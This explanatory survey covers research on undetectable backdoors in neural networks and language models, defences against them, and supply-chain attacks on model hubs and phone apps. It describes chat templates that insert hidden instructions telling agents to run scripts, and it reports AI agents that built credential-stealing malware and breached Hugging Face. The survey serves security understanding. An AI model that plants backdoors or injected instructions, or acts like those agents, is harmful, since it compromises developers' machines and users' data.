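Further training after delivery is not a reliable precaution. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can rewrite any neural network as one of similar size that gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every loss function, so training by gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. A developer would probably notice that the model had stopped learning, but would not know why.

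### Querying the model and reading its weights

Undetectability has an exact definition here. A tester A receives a model that came either from honest training or from the attacker, and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "honest". The tester's advantage is

|Pr[A outputs 1 on a backdoored model] − Pr[A outputs 1 on an honest model]|.

A tester who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and a perfect tester has an advantage of 1. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any higher power of n as n grows, where n is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key.

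A tester with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, while one with white-box access also has the architecture and every weight. The signature backdoor is undetectable with black-box access, but an engineer who reads the weights may find the part that checks signatures. She would then know that the model has a backdoor, though she still couldn't trigger it.

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a much narrower class of models. Random Fourier Features is a method from 2007 that produces a network with one hidden layer:

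h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ).

The software draws each gᵢ from a normal distribution and never changes it. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ.

The attacker chooses a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign and the model's answer flips.

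To detect this, a tester would have to notice that the gᵢ, which look normally distributed, lie in thin layers across one unknown direction. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that detecting these layers is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems being hard. The result holds even if the tester has the training data.

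The attacker runs the prescribed training on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers, so even a proof that the training was run as prescribed would miss this backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers. The attacker does give up non-replicability, because anyone who obtains one doctored input and its original can subtract one from the other to get s, and then use s on any input.

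Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. The attacker makes the random weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Researchers believe that detecting such a direction, called the sparse PCA problem, is hard because an efficient solution could also be used to find a planted clique, a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random graph. Nobody knows how to do that efficiently.

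In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine version with numpy and scipy, two free Python libraries for numerical work. They ran statistical tests on the models' weights and outputs and found no detectable difference between clean and backdoored models. A few standard tests can't confirm a theorem about all efficient tests, and they did not try to reproduce the lattice argument. Their more useful finding is that an attacker can build this backdoor with free software and without being a cryptographer.

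### A backdoor that more computing power barely helps to find

The white-box results from 2022 cover networks with a single hidden layer and testers with limited computing power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed both limits, but only for networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by a random matrix A with m rows. Training never changes A, and m is much smaller than n, so the layer compresses the input.
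- The later layers neither magnify small differences too much nor shrink large ones too much (mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz). Training can otherwise set them freely.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, as pixel values are.

The attacker picks a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1. He then draws each row of A at random, subject to the condition that its product with z is almost zero. It follows that

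A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the network gives almost the same output for x + z as for x. Only the first layer's random numbers come from a different procedure. The data, the weight updates and everything else about the training are the same as in an honest run.

This is hard to detect because honestly generated random matrices also have such vectors, although nobody knows how to find them efficiently. The attacker's procedure is slightly more likely to produce matrices that have more of them. When m is much smaller than n, nearly all random matrices have about the same number, so the bias is small.

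Bogdanov and colleagues measure the bias by total variation distance, which is the largest advantage any tester can have, however much computing power it uses. They prove the distance between honest and backdoored models, counting every weight, is at most about √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithms. If n is a million and m is 100, this bound is 0.01. A tester that starts with even odds would then be right at most about 50.5% of the time.

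They also show that the bound can't get much lower, because a simple test nearly reaches it. The test sums the squares of all the first-layer weights. This total averages mn in an honest matrix and about m less in a backdoored one, because each row of the backdoored matrix has almost no component along z. With the same n and m, the backdoor lowers a total of about 100 million by about 100, while honest totals vary by about 14,000 from one matrix to the next.

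This undetectability does not depend on any cryptographic assumption. If someone found a fast way to solve lattice problems, the backdoor would be just as hard to detect, but outsiders might be able to find pairs of inputs that work as well as the attacker's.

### What the owner of a backdoor gains

Bogdanov and colleagues define backdoor strength to measure how much better the owner can do than everyone else. Let δ₁ be the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve between two distinct inputs, and δ₀ the largest difference that the owner ever gets between x and x + z. The strength is

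δ₁ / δ₀.

A backdoor with a strength of 1 or less is pointless, because an outsider can do as well without it. Under standard assumptions about lattices, Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the strength for networks that meet the three constraints is at least roughly 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β), where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances.

By this measure, they argue, the 2022 backdoor for Random Fourier Features has a strength below one, so an outsider without the key can efficiently outdo the backdoor's owner. They credit the point to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Adversarial examples are slightly altered inputs that fool a model without any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their trigger changes an input far less than naturally occurring adversarial examples do, but they had not analysed what an outsider could find by searching for such inputs. The criticism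 leaves their proof of undetectability intact, but it means that a bank with such a model would have had much the same problem even if the trainer had been honest.

The new backdoor gives its owner a different, narrower power. He can make the network treat two different inputs as alike, which could cause a false match or hide a difference that matters. The second input has to be the first plus z, so he can't choose both freely, and he can't directly set the network's output to "administrator".

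In a small experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network turned each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. Adding a scaled-up z to a picture of an ankle boot moved its embedding much less than replacing the picture with one of another boot did. But the network had n = 784 and m = 256, so √(m/n) was 0.57, and such a loose bound gives the attacker very little assurance. Bogdanov and colleagues left the exact distance for future work.

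Bogdanov and colleagues also tested the backdoor in a single layer against several known search algorithms. With n = 100 and m = 10, the secret vector gave an output of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the shortest that the three algorithms in the main comparison found was 0.03, about 190 million times as long. But matrices of that size without a backdoor almost never have a vector whose output is so close to zero, so a tester with unlimited computing power could expose the backdoor by trying every candidate vector. They think that efficient testers would probably still fail, but they have not proved it.

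Ordinary classifiers don't meet the constraints. A network that sorts pictures into ten classes must reduce its internal numbers to ten at the end, which maps some very different internal states to the same output, so the experiment used embeddings instead. Most developers also train the first layer rather than leaving it random.

### Image classifiers that people actually use

Two papers from May 2026 apply the sparse PCA idea to standard image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) alter the final layers of an honestly trained classifier. They add random noise and a faint signal along a secret direction to some of the weights. The trigger is a faint pattern spread over the image. It produces a matching signal inside the network, which the altered layers pass along so that the classifier outputs the attacker's class.

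Choudhary and colleagues prove that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient tester can reliably tell this backdoored model from a copy with only the noise added. They also prove that the noise alone changes almost none of the classifier's answers, as long as the original classifier scores its top answer well above the others on nearly every input. The noise-only copy is therefore harmless, so an efficient detector that never flags a harmless model must also pass the backdoored one.

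Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training would not produce the noise-only copy. The objection is fair, because the theorem does not rule out a test that detects the noise itself. A model hub might be willing to reject every model with unexplained noise in its weights, since honest developers have little reason to add any. But the proof still rules out a detector that separates harmful models from harmless ones.

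The experiments show another gap. These are the average results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Network | Accuracy of original | Accuracy with noise only | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |

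The backdoor lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, usually enough for an ordinary accuracy check to expose it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which states only that a tester's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider. It doesn't specify the advantage for a network of any particular size, and the advantage may shrink too slowly to count as negligible in the cryptographic sense. The backdoor barely lowers the Vision Transformer's accuracy, so an accuracy check would be little use for that model.

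Choudhary and colleagues also ran three published detectors on nine combinations of network and dataset, and their average advantage was 0.12. The attack was less reliable on German traffic signs, where average success ranged from 61% to 75% and varied widely between runs. Fine-tuning on 1% of the training data cut the attack's success on ResNet-18 from 60.8% to 21.9% for traffic signs, but on CIFAR-10 the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time against the ConvNet and the Vision Transformer.

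Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial comparison but prove less. They train a network normally, find the direction inside it that best separates two classes, and strengthen the weights along that direction. They conjecture that no practical test could tell the result from an honestly trained model, but acknowledge that they have no proof. The 2022 proof needs a secret direction chosen at random, whereas an inspector could estimate the direction they strengthen from the model itself.

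Eggen and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer models on photographs and medical images. Attack success ranged from 85% to 100%. They also tried the same doctored images on the clean models. For one pair of blood cell types, the images fooled the clean Vision Transformer 0% of the time and the backdoored one 89% of the time. For one pair of tissue types, the figures were 96% and 100%, so the backdoor added almost nothing. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed for most of the Vision Transformers, but one ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%.

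### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a user may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, just as people wash their hands without first checking them for germs. The paper credits this analogy to Or Zamir.

The idea comes from older work on faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers, modulo some fixed number, gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out the u. Each attempt is right more often than not, so the user can repeat it with fresh random numbers and take the most common answer.

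The same trick works on a model whose correct answers follow a roughly linear rule. Suppose the attacker wants the model to get the input x* wrong. Instead of querying the model at x*, the defender queries it at two other points on a straight line with x*, chosen so that each point alone is a typical random input. She extrapolates from the two answers to x*, repeats the process with new pairs, and takes the median of the results. An ordinary accuracy test can't find the backdoor, but it would have caught a model that was corrupted on many typical inputs, so few of the answers she uses can be corrupted.

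The basic method loses precision. With n input variables, it needs a model that is accurate to within δ/20n on most inputs to guarantee an answer within δ at x*. For 100 variables and a tolerance of 1, the model has to be accurate to within 0.0005. If the noise in the true labels is not malicious, an improved method loses less precision and also prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down. The paper has a similar method for polynomials, whose loss of precision grows quickly with the degree.

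For some yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees or rules that depend on only a few inputs, the defender can build a complete clean model. She uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of inputs matter, then uses her own data to estimate how much each one matters, so the attacker cannot influence those estimates.

All of these methods depend on two conditions. First, the suspect model must be accurate on average, which the user can easily check with fresh labelled data. Second, the true relationship between inputs and answers must belong to a known, simple family, and the inputs must follow a known distribution. The user generally has to take this second condition on trust. The methods are also only worth using if they take fewer resources than training a new model.

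A cruder defence is to add random noise to an input several times and average the model's answers. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that this can neutralise a backdoor if the trigger changes the input less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger or, as the 2024 paper points out, corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near the targeted one. The line method avoids this problem because it queries the model across the full range of inputs.

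Nobody has found a comparably simple rule for recognising faces or continuing text, so these methods would not yet clean the door camera's model.

### How far the theorems reach towards language models

The gaps in these proofs do not protect customers who can only query a language model through a provider's service. The signature construction does not depend on how the original model works, so a provider could check every prompt for a valid signature and switch to different behaviour when it found one, and the customer could test for years without finding such a prompt.

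The theorems give an attacker much less assurance that a backdoor will go undetected when the customer has the weights. The white-box proofs for Random Fourier Features, ReLU networks and the deep networks of Bogdanov and colleagues all require a layer of random weights that training does not change, but developers normally train every layer of a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor in the initial random weights could survive that training. Choudhary and colleagues studied image classifiers, as did Eggen and colleagues.

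Two earlier constructions do apply to language models. Kalavasis and colleagues planted white-box undetectable backdoors using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. Bogdanov and colleagues call this far from practical and note that even the honest models in the construction must contain obfuscated circuits. Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the usual design for language models, so that nobody without the key can set off the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, this falls short of full white-box undetectability, so an inspector might still see that something has been added.

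Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on what attackers can do through poisoned data alone. Suppose the secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on the training examples. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples of her own can learn it by running the same training. A rule that is too hard for her to learn is therefore also too hard for the model, so the backdoor never works.

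Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when it depended on a key that is cryptographically hard to recover.

This constrains an outsider who can only slip examples into a dataset, but not a dishonest trainer, who can also choose the random numbers or edit the weights directly. Reconstructing the rule is also a different task from discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender in Kaneko's proof already has inputs labeled by whether they set off the backdoor, while a customer who has just received a model normally has no such inputs.

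## Model files and packages that run code when loaded

Malicious code in a model file or software package can act as soon as a developer opens the file or installs the package, whereas a backdoor does nothing until someone gives the model an input that contains the trigger. The code runs on the developer's computer and can usually reach the same files, passwords and networks as the developer.

### Pickle files

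Weights are only numbers, so a file that contains nothing else can't do anything by itself. But many models come in a more flexible format called pickle, which is built into Python, the language most machine-learning developers use. Pickle can save almost any object from a running program. Saving an object this way is called serialization, and rebuilding it from the file is called deserialization.

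A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Python can't rebuild every object just by filling in values, so the file may also name a function to call during loading and the values to pass to it. Whoever writes the file chooses the function. It might assemble a table of weights, but an attacker could choose one that starts another program. A developer who loads the model to test it before trusting it has then already run the attacker's code.

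In March 2026, someone uploaded a repository to Hugging Face under the name of Qwen2, a well-known language model. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), it held no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that gave the attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. The file was downloaded 108 times in three days. Hugging Face's scanners had either found no problem with it or not yet finished. In May, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described two supposed weight files that read sensitive files when opened and contacted outside servers. They also collected environment variables, the settings in which developers often keep access keys. Both reports concern code in the files rather than anything a model had learned.

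Newer formats such as Safetensors store weights without executable code. This stops the pickle attack, but many models also need their own code.

### Code that comes with the model

A library can run a model with a familiar design from its weights and a settings file. A model with a new kind of layer also needs Python code that defines what the layer does, which its developers usually publish in the same repository as the weights. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running language models, downloads and runs this code if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option. The code runs with all of the user's permissions, so the user is trusting everyone who can change the repository.

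In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) measured how common such code is on five hubs. They looked for repositories with a custom-code label or with file names that the loading software treats as code, and found about 46,000. Repositories often contain old or unused scripts, so the team traced which files could run during loading, which left 67,009 of 128,487 Python files. They then ran Bandit and Semgrep, two programs that search code for risky patterns without running it.

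| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Share of those flagged by Bandit | Share flagged by Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | 7.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | 31.9% | 4.5% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.0% | 12.5% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.2% | 38.5% |

Only a small share of models include custom code, but the number grows every year. On Hugging Face, developers created fewer than 100 repositories per month with custom code in late 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025.

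A flagged repository is not necessarily malicious, or even dangerous. About 78% of Bandit's findings on Hugging Face were low-risk Python `assert` statements, which programmers use to check their own assumptions. The two tools' results also differ so much for OpenCSG and ModelScope that the table is a poor guide to which hub is safest.

A model with safely stored weights can still come with code that opens pickle files. Nearly two-thirds of the weaknesses that Semgrep classified on Hugging Face involved unsafe deserialization, mostly through pickle. Bandit also found 3,803 places where a model's code downloads more files from Hugging Face in an unsafe way, so a user who reads every line in one of these repositories still hasn't read the files it will download.

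Siddiq and colleagues also tried four scanners that look for malware or malicious model files. The scanners found nothing in the code that runs during loading, but this is weak evidence that the code is harmless, because they mainly inspect saved model files and were not built to assess this sort of code.

### A safeguard that checked too early

Leaving trust_remote_code off is meant to stop a model's own code from running, but for a time it did not do so reliably in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio, which has about 7 million downloads a month. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traced several flaws to one mistake. The library checked for custom code while downloading a model, but loaded the code in a later step without checking again. Anything the check missed but the later step treated as code would run without the user's permission.

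One flaw arose because the check and the loading step recognised files differently. The check did not treat a file with a certain name as custom code, but the loading step ran it. Zaban and Shani showed that the model could still work normally afterwards, so the user would have no reason to suspect anything.

Another flaw was that the library downloaded and checked the model's settings, then fetched the rest of the repository in a separate request about 0.3 seconds later. If the repository's owner changed the settings between the two requests, the library would run code it had never checked. A user who started the download after the change would be safe, because the library would check the new settings.

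For any one download, such a coincidence is unlikely. If a repository has D first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, and the gap lasts w seconds, each change would catch on average

D × w / 86,400

users, since a day has 86,400 seconds. With 10,000 downloads a day (an invented figure) and a gap of 0.3 seconds, this comes to 0.035, or one victim for roughly every 29 changes. The owner of a popular repository could make the change briefly, reverse it, and repeat this until it worked.

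The remaining flaws arose because the check was part of the download function, so loading a model already saved on the user's disk could bypass the check. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) confirms that code could run even when the user had explicitly refused it.

Zafran, the security company where Zaban and Shani work, reported the first two flaws in March 2026. Hugging Face fixed the library at the end of April, and the full account appeared in July. Zaban and Shani demonstrated what an attacker could do but did not report any malicious repository that had used the flaws, so this case involves no poisoned model.

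Transformers has had similar problems. In June, *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported a separate flaw that bypassed the same option and could expose cloud credentials. Zaban and Shani found another, which let a repository's owner replace the code after the user had agreed to run it. The library printed a warning but still ran the new code. Reading the code before approving it therefore protects users only if the library loads the exact version they read.

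### Chat templates

A language model takes in one continuous stretch of text, so before each reply the software has to combine the standing instructions with the conversation so far and mark who wrote each part. A short program called the chat template does this, and it normally comes with the model.

Many applications run the template in a restricted environment where it can't open files or start other programs. The template can still add text that the model reads and the user never sees. Pillar Security (2025) demonstrated this in July with hidden instructions that took effect only for certain requests. An attacker could also make the hub's web page show a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one. Pillar Security, which had an interest in publicising the danger, said that Hugging Face and LM Studio, an application for running models at home, did not regard this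 as a flaw in their platforms. Their replies left users responsible for vetting models.

By November 2026 criminals were using the method. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, traces the five malicious models found in that month's scan of Hugging Face to two accounts. All five were in GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers.

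On 22 November the first account created 14 repositories, of which 12 were empty and named after models people were waiting for. The other two held the models with the hidden Windows program, but their chat templates were clean until the attacker added the command to extract and start the program four days later. Someone who inspected only the template on the first day would have approved it. These two models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Anyone who downloaded them before the change received the program without the instruction to run it.

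When a user's message included a common phrase, the template in each of the second account's three models added a false system instruction to download and run a script. The models contained no hidden program, and the instruction was dangerous only if the user had connected the model to an agent with permission to run commands.

Loading any of the five files therefore did no harm by itself. The instruction in the second account's models came from the template, so replacing the template would have removed it without changing the weights. The models would still have looked like backdoored ones to anyone testing them, because they behaved normally until the phrase appeared. Düzgün found no sign that anyone had poisoned the models' weights.

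Düzgün points out that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so 2,428 is an upper limit on the number of people affected by that date. The total had reached 2,807 when Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November, according to 黃's Hong Kong news report, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*.

### Models used as bait

The fake OpenAI release of May 2026 relied even less on the model. OpenAI had released the genuine Privacy Filter, which finds personal information in text, in April (The Hacker News, 2026). The attacker's copy of its description differed only in an instruction to run the malicious script. On Windows, the malware took passwords, login sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and files containing access keys. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run it to wipe the computer.

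The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The download count is therefore not a useful estimate of how many people the malware reached, although it may well have persuaded some of them that the repository was genuine. The attacker needed only OpenAI's name and a convincing page, and did not use a poisoned model.

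ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a campaign that the security company JFrog found in November and that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested. The first upload had the name of a fine-tuned Llama model, but its files contained a program for stealing credentials. The agent included the program both as custom code and in pickle files, and tried to attack through the chat template. Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, block these pickle files by default, and the transformers library blocks the template attack. Neither block protects a user who has switched on trust_remote_code.

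Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's access key and database password to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them. Five hours later the same account published a second fake model with no weights, and Hugging Face issued no warning about it. Its code searched for folders of stored models and the settings of nearby databases, so it seems to have targeted a company's model-serving system rather than a home computer. Both fake models were bait and had no learned behaviour to poison. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no data from real victims.

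Some attackers use the hub only to advertise. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that at the end of November, attackers put up 3,501 demonstration pages and at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty, to lead people looking for Roblox cheats to password-stealing malware.

### Compromised packages

The libraries that load and train models are programs, so a safer model file format can't keep malicious code out of them. Some packages can run code as soon as a developer installs them. VPNCentral's *Malicious npm package abused Hugging Face* describes a JavaScript package that did this. The package downloaded malware from a public Hugging Face repository and uploaded stolen files to private datasets on the same site, so its traffic looked like ordinary use.

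Unlike that package, LiteLLM is connected to machine learning. Attackers compromised its build system early in 2026. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the theft of cloud credentials but mention no change to any model. The attack came through the package itself, so its users were exposed even if every model they had was sound.

A compromised training library could add examples as it passes the data to the model, or alter the loss, while leaving the developer's stored dataset clean. The attacker would have much the same power over the model as the dishonest trainer in BadNets, even though the developer never hired them to train it.

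### From one computer to the training run

Suppose the firm that trains the door camera is honest, but one of its engineers opens a downloaded model that contains malicious code. The code can read whatever the engineer can read, including the employee photographs, the weights of earlier models and the access keys saved on her computer. Those keys may open the firm's cloud storage and training machines. Once the attacker has copied them, he can work from his own computer and no longer needs the code to run on hers.

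So far the attacker has only stolen things, but this becomes a training-time attack when he changes something that a later training run uses. He might add photographs of people in black-framed glasses to the stored dataset, edit the training program, or replace a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from which a run can resume). If he can write only to the dataset, he can do much the same as an outsider who contributes poisoned examples, but he can also see the rest of the data and try again if the first attempt fails. If he can edit the training program, he also controls the loss and the random numbers.

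He could instead replace the final weights after training. The customer would still receive a model with a backdoor, although this is no longer an attack on training. In either case the firm would sign the model and deliver it in good faith.

The changes can be small. An attacker could copy the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed, or the 100 traces that Boisvert and colleagues needed, into a dataset in seconds. A hash of the dataset would reveal the change, but only if someone had computed it before the break-in and kept it where the attacker couldn't replace it.

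The attack can also spread to people who never opened the original file. Loading software keeps a local copy, or cache, of each model it downloads. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who replaces the code in a cached copy, so that it runs the next time someone loads the model, even though the online repository is still clean. They also describe an attacker who takes over a trusted developer's hub account, possibly using stolen access keys, and publishes an altered model there. Users who had switched on trust_remote_code for that developer's models would then run the attacker's code.

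Attackers have already completed much of this route. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code inside Hugging Face, then took credentials and reached several internal clusters. *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports no evidence that the intruder tampered with public models. None of the malicious 2026 uploads described here is known to have led to a poisoned training run. The uploaders mostly wanted passwords, wallets and computing power, which are much easier to sell than a backdoor in somebody else's model. But the investigators studied the malware, not the models that victims trained afterwards, so they would probably have missed any poisoning.

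Wiping an infected computer and replacing its credentials, as HiddenLayer recommends, stops the theft but does not repair a dataset or model that the attacker has already changed. The door camera firm would also have to work out when the infection began and compare its photographs, training program and saved weights with copies from before that date. If it had already trained the camera model on the doctored photographs, removing the malware would not remove the backdoor from the model.

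## Applications that carry a model or supply its training data

The firm that trained the door camera's model might also put it in a phone app so that guards can check faces at a side gate. Anyone who downloads the app then has a copy of the model. An Android app is a single package file, and free tools can unpack it, replace a file inside and pack it up again, which is called repackaging. An attacker could repackage the guards' app with an altered model and offer it to them as an update.

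Other apps help to train a model. A keyboard app, for example, may learn from what people type and send the results to its developer. Someone who tampers with that process can affect everyone who uses the resulting model, whereas someone who alters a model packaged in an app affects only the people who install that copy. Altering a packaged model is also not poisoning as defined earlier, because it happens after training.

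### Adding a backdoor to a finished model

People who install an app don't check the design of the model inside it, so an attacker can add a second network that detects the trigger. A BadNets trainer could not do this. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) added such a network to compiled models, which have already been converted into the form that phones run.

Their tool first turns the compiled model back into a diagram of its calculations. It then adds a branch from the input to the output. The branch contains a trigger detector, a small network that estimates the probability g(x) that image x contains the trigger. Let f(x) be the original model's answer and t the attacker's answer, and let c equal 1 if g(x) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The altered model's output is

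c · t + (1 − c) · f(x).

When the trigger is present, c is 1 and the attacker's answer replaces the original one; otherwise, c is 0 and the original answer passes through unchanged. The attack doesn't change the original weights, so the attacker doesn't need the training data or any knowledge of what the model does.

The attacker has to train the detector, but can do this in advance and use it on many apps. Li and colleagues needed about an hour and five photographs of each trigger. They pasted the trigger into 13,394 public images at varying sizes, angles and brightness, and pasted other objects into further copies so that the detector would not react to every object that looked out of place.

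Thirty people then took photographs with and without the triggers. The detector recognised an alert icon on a phone screen in 89.3% of the photographs that contained it, a face mask in 73.2% and a handwritten "T" in 58.1%. These are attack success rates as defined earlier. The 93.5% success rate in the paper's abstract is the detector's accuracy across photographs with and without the icon.

The added branch lowered the accuracy of five standard image classifiers by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, because the detector sometimes registered a trigger that wasn't there. The branch slowed each classification by at most 1.3 milliseconds.

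DeepPayload did worse in a later test by Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), reported in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*. With a handwritten "T", the attack worked 83.9% of the time on average on 11 models from real apps and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. On two large standard networks, accuracy fell by more than 35 points, compared with the 0.9 that Li and colleagues had measured on the same two designs. Wei and colleagues suggest that the branch disrupts how large networks process images, but this seems unlikely because the branch runs alongside the original network and changes none of its layers. A detector that wrongly reacted to about half of all ordinary photographs would explain the loss better, and would also explain why the attack succeeded more often on these two networks than on smaller ones.

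In another attack, Wei and colleagues rebuilt the app models in a trainable form, collected pictures to match each model's labels, and retrained the models on a poisoned mixture. The attack worked 96.4% of the time, barely changed average accuracy, and added no branch that an inspector could find. But its trigger is a faint pattern computed separately for each image, so the attacker would probably have to alter the image itself rather than hold something up to the camera.

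### How many apps an attacker could alter

Li and colleagues collected 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained models their tool might handle. After they replaced the model in each, 54 of the 116 apps still ran without crashing, including a payment app with more than 100 million downloads. The researchers altered only their own copies, so the result shows that an attacker could repackage these 54 apps but doesn't show that anyone had.

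In demonstrations on a few of the apps, a driving app reported "no stopping" when a stop sign had a trigger sticker on it, and an app that reads out the value of banknotes to blind people took a marked 20-euro note for 500 Hungarian forints. In a face login app, the attacker can set t to the numbers the model produces for the owner's face, so that anyone who shows the trigger can log in as the owner.

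The attack failed on 62 apps. In 34, the developer had added a defence against repackaging, such as checking the app's signature each time it runs. In the other 28, the tool could not read the model or handle its inputs, problems that a more determined attacker could fix.

In *MalModel*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a similar branch to run malware. A model usually stores each weight in four bytes, and changing the last few alters the weight's value only slightly. They replaced those bytes with pieces of a malicious program. In one test, they hid a 2.09-megabyte program in a 4.73-megabyte model, which lost only 0.4% of its accuracy. They also changed the software that runs the model so it would reassemble and start the program when the trigger appeared. This is packed malware rather than a backdoor in the model's answers. It occupies bytes within the weights, so nobody could remove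 it by cutting off the end of the file, as they could with the Windows program in November's Hugging Face files.

The largest recent count comes from *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool that an app store could use to mark models so that their owners can recognise stolen copies. The mark is a backdoor with a harmless purpose. The model gives a chosen wrong answer to pictures with a secret pattern, and the owner tests a suspected copy for that answer. The tool adds the backdoor without training, by calculating new values for some of the weights and writing them into the model.

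| Study | Apps with models | Apps successfully altered |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 116 | 54 (47%) |
| Hua and colleagues | 58 | 24 (41%) |
| Huang, Zhang and colleagues | 403 | 327 (81%) |

The studies chose different apps and their tools could read different formats, so the higher figure for 2025 does not mean that apps have become easier to attack. The journal version of *MalModel* (2026) repeats the earlier 41% figure rather than reporting a new measurement.

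Encryption made little difference in the 2025 study. Developers had encrypted only 21 of the 1,366 models in the 403 apps, and the tool extracted 19 of those while the apps were running. Altering a model unnoticed can still be difficult without suitable data. In tests on standard models, the mark reduced accuracy by less than one point when the researchers had pictures like those used in training, but by up to 12.8 points when they had neither the pictures nor the list of labels.

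### Getting the altered app onto someone's phone

Anyone can download an app and alter their own copy, but Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on models in phone apps, that this alone does not harm other users. Someone else has to install the altered copy. For most backdoors, the trigger then has to reach that person's phone, and the user normally decides what to photograph or type. The driving app is an exception, because an attacker can put a sticker on a road sign and wait for a user to drive past. To bypass the face login, the attacker has to get the altered app onto the owner's phone and then gain physical access to the phone.

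Repackaging an app is easy. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, repackaged 97.7% of 20,769 harmless Android apps without errors. This is an upper limit on the share an attacker could use, because an app can be repackaged without errors and still fail to run, as many did for Li and colleagues.

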